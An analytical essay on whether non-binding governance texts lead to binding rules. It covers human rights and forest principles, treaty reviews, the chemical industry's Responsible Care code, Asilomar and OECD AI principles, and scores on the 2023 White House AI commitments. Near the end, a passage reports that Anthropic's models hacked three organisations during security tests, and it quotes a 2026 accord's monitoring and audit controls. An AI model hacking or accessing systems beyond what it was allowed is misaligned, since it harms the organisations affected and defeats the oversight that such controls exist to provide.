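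Some of this legislation would probably have come without Ruggie. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom had been sewing clothes for Western brands. French campaigners and legislators cited the disaster throughout their debate, and it created much of the pressure for a law. Parliament could have responded by banning certain imports or making brands liable for every accident at a supplier. Instead it required a process very like the one in the Guiding Principles, and Germany and the EU did the same. The principles' clearest effect was therefore on the form of the laws.

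In 2014 a divided Human Rights Council voted to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights, with the United States and the EU's members voting against. More than a decade of talks has produced several drafts but no treaty. This supports Ruggie's forecast that a treaty would be slow, although campaigners could answer that the Guiding Principles gave Western governments a respectable reason to oppose one.

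### Why only one of the two hardened

The most important difference is probably that France could act without anyone else's consent. French legislators have power over companies based in France, and through them some influence over suppliers abroad. A forest treaty needed the signatures of the governments that opposed it, because no coalition of willing countries could regulate logging in the same way in a country that stayed out.

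Trade gave importing countries one way to influence foreign forests. In 2023 the EU passed a law against selling beef, soy, palm oil, timber and some other goods produced on recently deforested land, though it has since postponed the start twice. The law owes little to the Forest Principles, which discourage unilateral restrictions on the timber trade.

The Guiding Principles also gave legislators steps to copy. A parliament can turn "identify the harm, act on it, check and report" into a statute by adding a few definitions and a penalty, but it can do little with a clause directing countries to follow their own policies and take agreed methods into account if applicable.

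The comparison is a useful test of Floridi's four indicators. The Forest Principles had a promise of review, and the Forum had a five-year deadline to consider a legal framework, yet neither led to a treaty. The Guiding Principles had no sunset clause and no timetable for a binding text, but they gave specific duties to companies and states, and the Council appointed a working group to promote them. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that a review date does little if opponents of a stronger text will still be able to veto one then.

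AI has features of both cases. A government can set conditions for any model that a company sells in its market, wherever the developer trained it. It has much less control over a model that a foreign developer uses only internally, and the forest talks are the closer precedent for that risk.

### Whether binding treaties do better

A 2022 systematic review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance. This casts doubt on the idea that a strong text would have worked, which people who regret a weak one usually assume. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies of what treaties had achieved, as one of them explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to be pooled in a meta-analysis.

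The researchers then looked for treaty features associated with success. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties more effective. Enforcement was the only feature under the negotiators' control that showed this potential. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, an earlier protocol apparently for the same review, had listed enforcement among several planned subgroup analyses, which makes it less likely that the researchers found this result only by trying many comparisons. The protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties, so a non-binding text could have some enforcement in this sense.

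The review also found that successful treaties seemed to work more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes. A declaration could in principle do this too, but the review covered treaties and did not compare them with non-binding texts. Enforcement clauses were also not assigned at random. Governments may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are. The review's finding on enforcement is a reason to lower the estimated benefit of a strong AI treaty that lacks enforcement, but not to raise the estimated benefit of a weak declaration.

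There is less direct evidence on non-binding texts. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries with severe shortages. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, eleven months after adoption and again after four years. Both times, most interviewees said the code had not significantly changed policy or regulation. Interviews can miss a gradual change in attitudes, but people who work on the subject would probably have noticed an effect within four years.

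The evaluation explained the failure using three conditions for an effective health treaty that Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen had proposed in earlier work. Taking part must be in the participants' interests, an institution must promote compliance or penalise non-compliance, and well-resourced groups must campaign for the agreement. A promise that requires little of companies selling AI models can easily meet the first condition, but a promise to delay a profitable release would depend heavily on the other two.

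### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A pledge by competing companies resembles much of AI governance more closely than a treaty between states does. The American chemical industry made such a pledge in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

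Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and reported its own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but in the first decade it expelled nobody for this.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions reports that US law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

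Companies that joined were dirtier for their branch of the industry than companies that stayed out, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. One possible reason is that membership made good and bad companies look alike, which protected the bad ones from pressure.

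The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50 percent over the period, but a comparison with non-members showed that joining the programme had not produced the improvement. Without that comparison, a trade association could have credited the reduction to its code. King and Lenox could not rule out from their data that the programme had pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them.

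Later researchers challenged the method and reached a harsher conclusion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, pointed out that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that joined were those that found it hardest to cut pollution, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. The fixed-effects estimate avoids this problem, but it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The data on changes in production were also poor, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

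*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with self-selection by using facts about a company's other plants. If a chemical company faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure shouldn't directly affect emissions at the company's plant in Louisiana. Any effect of membership on the Louisiana plant is then easier to attribute to the programme. The study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. An earlier version had found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7 to 9 percent only in some versions of the model. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but none of these analyses found an average benefit.

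When the same two researchers studied accidents, however, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. By their calculation, even that smaller reduction would be worth $180 million a year.

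A code without penalties helped with explosions but failed with routine emissions, perhaps because explosions destroy a company's own equipment and make the news, while emissions mostly harm other people. If the pattern carries over to AI, voluntary texts should work best where a failure hurts the developer itself, such as the theft of a model. They should work worst where safety measures mainly protect outsiders and delay the developer or reduce its sales.

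King and Lenox thought that self-regulation needed penalties administered by "informed outsiders". They cited the nuclear power industry, whose association could pass a bad assessment to the federal regulator, and the regulator once shut a plant down. The chemical industry later adopted part of the idea, making third-party certification compulsory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped the industry's programme to "achieve its promise".

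The evidence so far on third-party certification is less encouraging. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions either. An auditor who checks whether a company has a management system may have little influence on the company's emissions. AI companies that admit independent evaluators also bring in informed outsiders, but under most current promises those outsiders cannot impose a penalty.

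The chemical studies cannot provide a numerical estimate for AI. A voluntary AI text may cover only half a dozen frontier developers, with no large group of similar non-signatories for comparison. AI also lacks anything like the emissions register, and King and Lenox observed that their study would have been almost impossible in an industry with less public reporting. Even if an AI agreement only made developers publish comparable incident figures, researchers could use those figures to evaluate the next agreement.

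### Whether a code changes individual decisions

Even a company that means to keep its promises has to get its engineers to act on them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code helps, using the one from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that raised ethical problems, and asked what they would do. Some participants first received the code and an instruction to consider it, while a control group did not.

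The ACM's code made no significant difference to the answers. Murphy-Hill thought the ACM was right to maintain a code but said the team had been "unable to find any effect" on decisions (NC State University, 2018).

The sample was too small to exclude a modest effect. If the 168 participants were divided evenly, a standard calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. The answers were also hypothetical. A developer facing a deadline and a manager might give the code even less attention, or might use it as a reason to refuse.

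The experiment provides good evidence about texts that people merely read, but very little about texts that change an organisation's routine. For example, a frontier safety framework (a company's published policy on dangerous model capabilities) can require a named executive to approve a release. This requirement could affect the release even if no engineer read the framework.

The researchers did notice that participants who already knew a news story about a similar case were less likely to say they would do the same. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, this finding rests on only a very small sample. Nobody had assigned the news stories at random, so the link may exist because developers who care more about ethics read more about scandals.

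## The Asilomar and OECD principles

If a text does little when people merely read it, its effect may depend largely on whether an organisation keeps it in use. Two early sets of AI principles allow a rough comparison. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 came out of a conference, and nobody had the job of applying them. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies and whose permanent staff regularly review national policies.

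### How the Asilomar conference chose its principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, held the conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that within about a year, the US National Institutes of Health turned the biologists' containment principles into guidelines for the research it funded. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants, but no funder has enforced the AI principles in this way.

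According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read existing reports on AI, condensed their views into a list, and asked the invited participants to suggest changes before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the revised list, improving some principles, adding others, and writing competing versions of several. The organisers then asked all the participants which versions they supported and kept only principles with at least 90 percent support, so eleven people in a group of 100 could remove a principle by withholding their support.

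That threshold favours wording that people can read in different ways. Principle 19, for example, advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who signed the principles, took it to mean that safety researchers should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Another signatory, Dan Weld, agreed with the sentence but disliked what it seemed to imply. He thought talk of imminent superhuman AI distracted from nearer problems such as job losses.

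Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, defended some of the vagueness. He told Gizmodo in 2017 that he hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, because the main thing was to get developers to think about consequences at all. This is a reasonable aim for a first discussion, but if a principle has many acceptable interpretations, a critic will struggle to show that anyone has broken it.

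The institute's account does not identify the versions that lost. The clearest statement of a stronger alternative comes from Bill Hibbard, a researcher who had attended the institute's previous conference but was not invited to this one. He explained why he would not sign in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017). Under principle 7, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, and under principle 8, a system that takes part in judicial decisions should come with explanations. Hibbard wanted the public to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, whether or not it had harmed anyone.

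He expected the objection that such openness would help malicious developers, and replied that Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, was a reason not to trust respectable companies either. He also thought malicious developers would need large amounts of data, computing and electricity, which governments could detect. His essay shows what the principles lacked, but not that anyone at the conference proposed a general transparency rule and lost. The Asilomar Principles may therefore not be a weakened text, strictly speaking.

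### Racing, self-improvement and shared benefit

The principle on racing reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It includes no commitment to slow down. In 2017 there were also no agreed safety standards for advanced AI, so it was unclear what counted as cutting a corner. Two laboratories could race each other to a release and still claim to comply if they had shared some safety research.

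The principle on recursive self-improvement sounds firmer. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Only three of the 23 principles use "must". But the principle doesn't specify who has to impose the measures or how strict they should be. And because it covers only systems "designed" to improve or copy themselves, a company whose models do much of the work on their successors could say that it designed them as programming tools.

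Three of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with shared benefit. Under number 14, AI should benefit and empower "as many people as possible", and under number 15, people should share its economic gains broadly. Hibbard objected that a society might satisfy both even if the owners of AI systems made huge fortunes and people who had lost their jobs received subsistence payments. Number 23 goes further and reserves superintelligence for "the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Read literally, this would rule out building it mainly for a company's shareholders, but a company can always argue that its products benefit humanity too.

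### Who used the Asilomar Principles

The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Elon Musk. They signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything, but supporters still used the signatures to suggest industry backing. When Kevin Kiley, a California assemblyman, introduced a resolution endorsing the principles in 2018, he told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them.

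The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is a resolution supporting the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for related public policy. The state Senate passed it unanimously in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The resolution created no duties for companies and did not need to go through a fiscal committee. The vote is weak evidence of political commitment, because legislators had almost nothing to lose by supporting the resolution.

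In 2023 the California State Assembly adopted a second resolution by 74 votes to none (Plural Policy, *ACR 96*, 2023). In its analysis, an Assembly committee called the resolution "virtually identical" to the first and the principles as relevant as ever. The committee also said the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits. California's 2025 law on frontier models drew on a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned from academics, and the two unanimous votes for the Asilomar Principles seem to have contributed little to the law.

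In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted Asilomar principle 20, which calls for planning for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and complained that this was not happening. The institute thus used a widely accepted principle as a standard for criticism, as defenders of soft law would hope, but the laboratories did not pause.

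It is hard to link any signatory's conduct to the principles. Perhaps the best candidate is OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This is a stronger commitment than the Asilomar principle on racing, and conversations at the conference may have encouraged it. But the Charter does not cite Asilomar, and OpenAI had already said at its founding in 2015 that it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole.

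The Asilomar principles rule out little, as Elon Musk's record shows. He signed them, and in 2023 he signed the pause letter and launched a new AI company, xAI. He could argue that a more careful competitor would make AI safer, which is consistent with all 23 principles.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, argued that norms can restrain powerful actors without legal penalties. His example was the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, which the United States had never joined but, he said, still obeyed. In late 2024, though, the US government agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The treaty is also binding on most of the world's countries, many of which destroyed their stockpiles because of it, so any restraint it produced in the United States came from a much stronger text than a list of principles.

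Blue and Hogan think the Asilomar process did some harm. They argue that an invitation-only meeting of experts let the industry define the problem, gave the public a finished list to accept, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. The invitation list and Hibbard's exclusion support their point about participation. Their claim that the process strengthened industry's control over regulation needs more evidence, since California regulated frontier models even after its legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

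### The OECD principles and the G20 version

In 2018 the OECD set up an expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group proposed a text, which government delegates turned into a formal OECD recommendation, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental document on AI and counts all 38 current OECD members and eight other countries among its adherents.

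The OECD recommendation has five principles for people and organisations that develop or operate AI, and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability. OECD recommendations create no legal obligation, but adherents make a political commitment to do their best to carry them out.

The OECD generally decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the text. A threat to do so would have been credible, because in the same month the Trump administration declined to join the Christchurch Call, a non-binding pledge against terrorist content online, over concerns about free speech. Several phrases in the OECD principles would have reassured a reluctant government, such as those saying developers should provide information "appropriate to the context" and safeguards "consistent with the state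 of art". The wording alone does not show whether the United States asked for these phrases.

A month later the Group of 20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's but left out the OECD's definitions. The G20 governments "supported" the five principles addressed to those who develop and operate AI, but only "took note" of the five recommendations addressed to governments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

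China and Russia accepted a principle that asks AI developers and operators to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". A binding treaty with those words would probably have provoked months of argument about what they required. The two governments' easy acceptance suggests that neither expected the principle to affect how it used AI at home. The G20 version reached more countries than the OECD could alone, but it required almost no change from the new participants.

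The OECD text helped create an institution. Governments founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to support research on responsible AI, and built it around a shared commitment to the OECD recommendation (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). The Asilomar Principles have not led to a comparable institution.

### How the definition travelled

The OECD's most influential wording was its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version defined one as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission reused part of this in its April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, but limited it to software built with techniques on an attached list. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed dropping the list and using broader language. The OECD revised its own definition that November,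 and the final AI Act of 2024 followed the revision closely.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | What the outputs influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | "human-defined objectives" | "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "the environments they interact with" |
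| Parliament's position, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |

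Influence seems to have run in both directions. "Content" was in the Commission's proposal two and a half years before the OECD added it, and the Parliament published "explicit or implicit objectives" a few months before the OECD did. The OECD was already revising its text by then, so the Parliament may have taken that phrase from the OECD's discussions. In either case, the soft text and the binding one developed together, so the usual account, in which soft law comes first and hard law copies it, is too simple.

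The AI Act's preamble is better evidence of borrowing than similar wording alone. It says that the Act's definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations, so that companies have legal certainty and other countries can accept it. The remaining differences are small. For instance, the OECD says that AI systems vary in how far they adapt after deployment, while the Act says that a system "may" adapt.

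The definition also spread outside the EU. A 2020 US statute on federal AI research used the 2019 version almost word for word, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty uses the revised one. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination and California's 2025 law on frontier models are also close to the revised version, even though California's legislators had endorsed Asilomar by name and never passed a resolution praising the OECD. Legislative drafters need definitions, and "shared prosperity" is much harder to put into a statute. The spread is still uneven. Faveri and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, as observing that state governors' executive orders on AI do not define it consistently.

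However, borrowing the OECD's definition does not give a law any safeguards. The 2020 American statute has nearly the same definition as the OECD's 2019 text, but it mostly organises government research and does not require developers to make their models safe. Colorado legislators required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination, but that duty did not come from the OECD's definition. The EU also added the AI Act's bans and fines itself. Counting every law with OECD wording as a success for AI safety would therefore include some laws that do nothing for it.

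The definition still matters in practice because it determines which systems a law covers. The Commission's original list of techniques included statistical methods, which worried makers of ordinary software. Under the final wording, a system must "infer" how to generate its outputs, which probably excludes some simple programs. Aligning with the OECD may have narrowed the Act in this way, and may also have made it easier to pass and apply.

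### Burri's account of how ethics becomes law

The international lawyer Thomas Burri argues that companies, engineers and campaigners developed ethical norms for AI outside the usual channels of international law, and that legislators then absorbed those norms into domestic law. He calls this norm diffusion. On this account, non-binding lists of principles can matter together even if each one is vague and unenforced, because they establish which problems a law should address.

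Burri tested the idea by comparing the Commission's 2021 proposal with earlier ethics texts. He found counterparts for three groups of duties on providers of high-risk AI:

- The rules on training data reflected earlier warnings about bias, though they were far more detailed.
- The transparency rules had precedents in several lists, including the Asilomar Principles and a charter by the IEEE, an association of engineers.
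- The rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity corresponded to calls for safe AI, which Asilomar had expressed only in general terms.

He could not easily trace the rest. The proposal required providers to run a risk management system, assess whether their products met the rules, register them and keep technical records. He found no call for a comprehensive risk management system in the ethics texts he examined, and the idea of regulating AI more strictly as its risks rise was also largely missing. So the ethics texts seem to have influenced which topics the law covers, while the procedures that make it enforceable seem to have come mainly from elsewhere, most likely from EU product safety law, which already used conformity assessments.

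Burri also thought the proposed law kept some of the softness of ethics. It let providers judge which remaining risks were acceptable and let most of them assess their own compliance. It dealt with discrimination indirectly, through data quality and transparency, and gave people no right to an explanation. A company might therefore satisfy a binding rule by completing the right procedure, whatever the outcome. A vague principle can remain vague even after it becomes a binding duty.

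His evidence has a weakness that he partly acknowledges when he describes diffusion as messy and without clear causes. European law had rules on discrimination, personal data and product safety long before the AI ethics lists, and legislators could have reached similar rules for AI by extending those laws. The Act's preamble gives firmer evidence of one text's influence, because it names the 2019 ethics guidelines that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for the Commission and lists their seven principles.

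The final Act is also firmer in places than the proposal Burri studied. For example, it gives people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation. Legislators can strengthen some weak provisions once they have a binding text to amend, which is harder with principles that have no legislature behind them.

### Whether the OECD text led towards binding rules

Under the 2019 recommendation, an OECD committee had to monitor implementation and report within five years. The OECD published reviews in 2021 and 2023 that described national AI strategies, advisory bodies and experiments with regulation, and in 2024 it published a full review of Germany's AI policy. Much of the information came from governments. Governments may do more if they know they will have to report, but the reviews were not designed to measure that. Canada and China had published AI strategies in 2017,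 and France and Germany in 2018, so the recommendation could not have caused those strategies.

Ministers did at least revise the principles when the five-year deadline came, in May 2024, to cover disinformation, environmental sustainability and cooperation between countries with different rules. The most relevant change for safety was a recommendation that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways or risk causing undue harm.

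This addition came after a similar provision in a draft of binding law. The Commission's 2021 proposal already said that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it, while the OECD's 2019 text had mentioned human control as a possible safeguard. The revised principle also leaves open who should build the mechanism and who decides when it is appropriate. Still, the OECD could correct an omission because it had a committee and a date for reviewing the text, whereas the Asilomar list still has the same 23 principles.

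Of the most prominent international AI texts, Floridi judged only the OECD principles arguably iterative. They meet two of his four indicators because they came with a review and monitoring. They miss the other two because they set no timetable for a binding successor and their duties apply to broad groups rather than particular bodies. Floridi attributes their success to the institutions around them, namely the OECD's existing reviews and the EU's power to legislate. The Asilomar Principles, which he does not assess, do not clearly meet any of the four.

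His "only" is harder to defend. He classes UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as substitutive and says it created no monitoring mechanism. But the Recommendation has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation, and UNESCO has used a readiness assessment based on it in dozens of countries. UNESCO also asks its 193 member states to apply the Recommendation through legislation or other measures. It may still lead to nothing further, but by Floridi's own indicators it is closer to the OECD principles than he allows.

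He may also give the OECD too much credit for the AI Act. The European Parliament called for legislation on robotics in 2017, and the Commission's expert group published its guidelines a month before the OECD adopted its principles. Floridi, who was a member of that group, names its work as a source of the Act and as an example of iterative soft law. The EU would almost certainly have regulated AI without the OECD. But it would have needed another definition of AI, and American states and the Council of Europe might not have chosen the same one.

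## Voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

American AI companies have twice made voluntary promises to the White House, both times without the kind of staff and review dates that support the OECD's principles. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments but set up no way to check them. Researchers have scored the companies on those commitments. In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained a one-page accord that brings in outside auditors. On the day of the signing, a senator blocked a bill for compulsory government review, so the accord can be used to test whether a voluntary text displaced a law.

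### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model, and offer bounties to outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would also develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society, such as discrimination, and to use AI on large problems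 such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could therefore release its best model without most of the promises applying to it. In September the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the same company's previous best, which made more sense for the smaller firms that were joining.

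Licensing was a stronger option than voluntary promises, and Sam Altman had told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. But licensing needed an act of Congress, while the White House could collect promises immediately.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Some binding rules came quickly, in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The commitments probably did not cause this, since the administration was already drafting the order when it announced them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the commitments formally remained in place.

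However, there was little to hold companies to these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it could do so only while it was in office.

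### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the original text. The bounty commitment, for example, became two indicators: whether a company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered AI systems. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator produced 480 scores.

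A company received a point only if its own public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two of them scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of the yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the promises were vague.

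The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. It earned its four points for joining a forum, reporting its model's capabilities, doing safety research and working on privacy. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while every other company had signed more than fifteen months before it.

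| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Bounties for outside reports | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for watermarking, is misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of that half received full marks because they had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

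Weight security has two figures because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17 percent, but the table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent. Weight security comes last either way, and the overall average barely changes.

Some individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies had joined an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, since they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models. No company received the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

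### What the scores measure

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it. If 80 percent of companies restricted access to their model weights and a quarter of those described the restrictions in public, the score would be 20 percent. It would also be 20 percent if only a fifth of companies restricted access and all of them said so.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only the public reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so a low score for weight security is weak evidence of bad conduct. The low score for bounties is more worrying. A bounty programme cannot attract reports if nobody has heard of it, so a company with a working one has every reason to advertise it.

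The scores can also be too generous. The researchers generally accepted companies' documents as evidence, and they gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta received the child protection point for working with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse. The researchers did reject some claims. Salesforce received no point for its bug bounty programme because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

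The researchers also caution that yes-or-no scores hide differences in quality, and that some promises made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. Clauses such as "protect children" were so broad that the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping them.

Even a perfect measure of the companies' conduct would not show whether the promises caused it. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the first signing. Adobe and Microsoft helped found the main industry coalition on content provenance in 2021. Every company reported its model's capabilities, but doing so also helps sell the model.

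The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. The two groups signed only two months apart, so the gap is weak evidence that the promises gradually changed behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. The same explanation could account for why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74 percent and everyone else 41 percent.

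The Forum is probably the best candidate for an effect of the promises. The signatories had promised to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards, and four of them announced the Forum five days after the July signing. An association takes longer than five days to plan, so the companies may have promised something they had already decided to do. Still, the public promise could have made them set it up sooner.

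A better test would also score the same companies on what they had published before July 2023, and would include some developers that never signed. If scores rose a lot among signatories and changed little among the others, that would be decent evidence of an effect. Wang and colleagues recommend a simpler step for future texts, in which each company reports after about six months on what it has done for each commitment and clarifies what it would have done anyway.

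Binding duties would not necessarily have produced a much better record. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), by Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, cites a review that used public records and could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 binding federal AI requirements. However, those requirements applied to government agencies.

The higher score for voluntary promises, 53 against 40, does not mean that they work better than binding ones, because the two studies used different standards of proof and a federal agency with few technical staff is in a very different position from Google. Like the company scores, the review could miss work that was done without published evidence. It is still a useful baseline, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone has carried out even a legally binding text. A low public score for a voluntary text is therefore not by itself evidence that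 the lack of legal force was to blame.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House asked for new promises in 2026, when people were much more anxious about AI than in 2023. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during security tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. All but xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon had signed then too, but were not among the six. The Accord's name reflects politics more than any technical threshold, since an executive order of the same day told the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

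The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
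3. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
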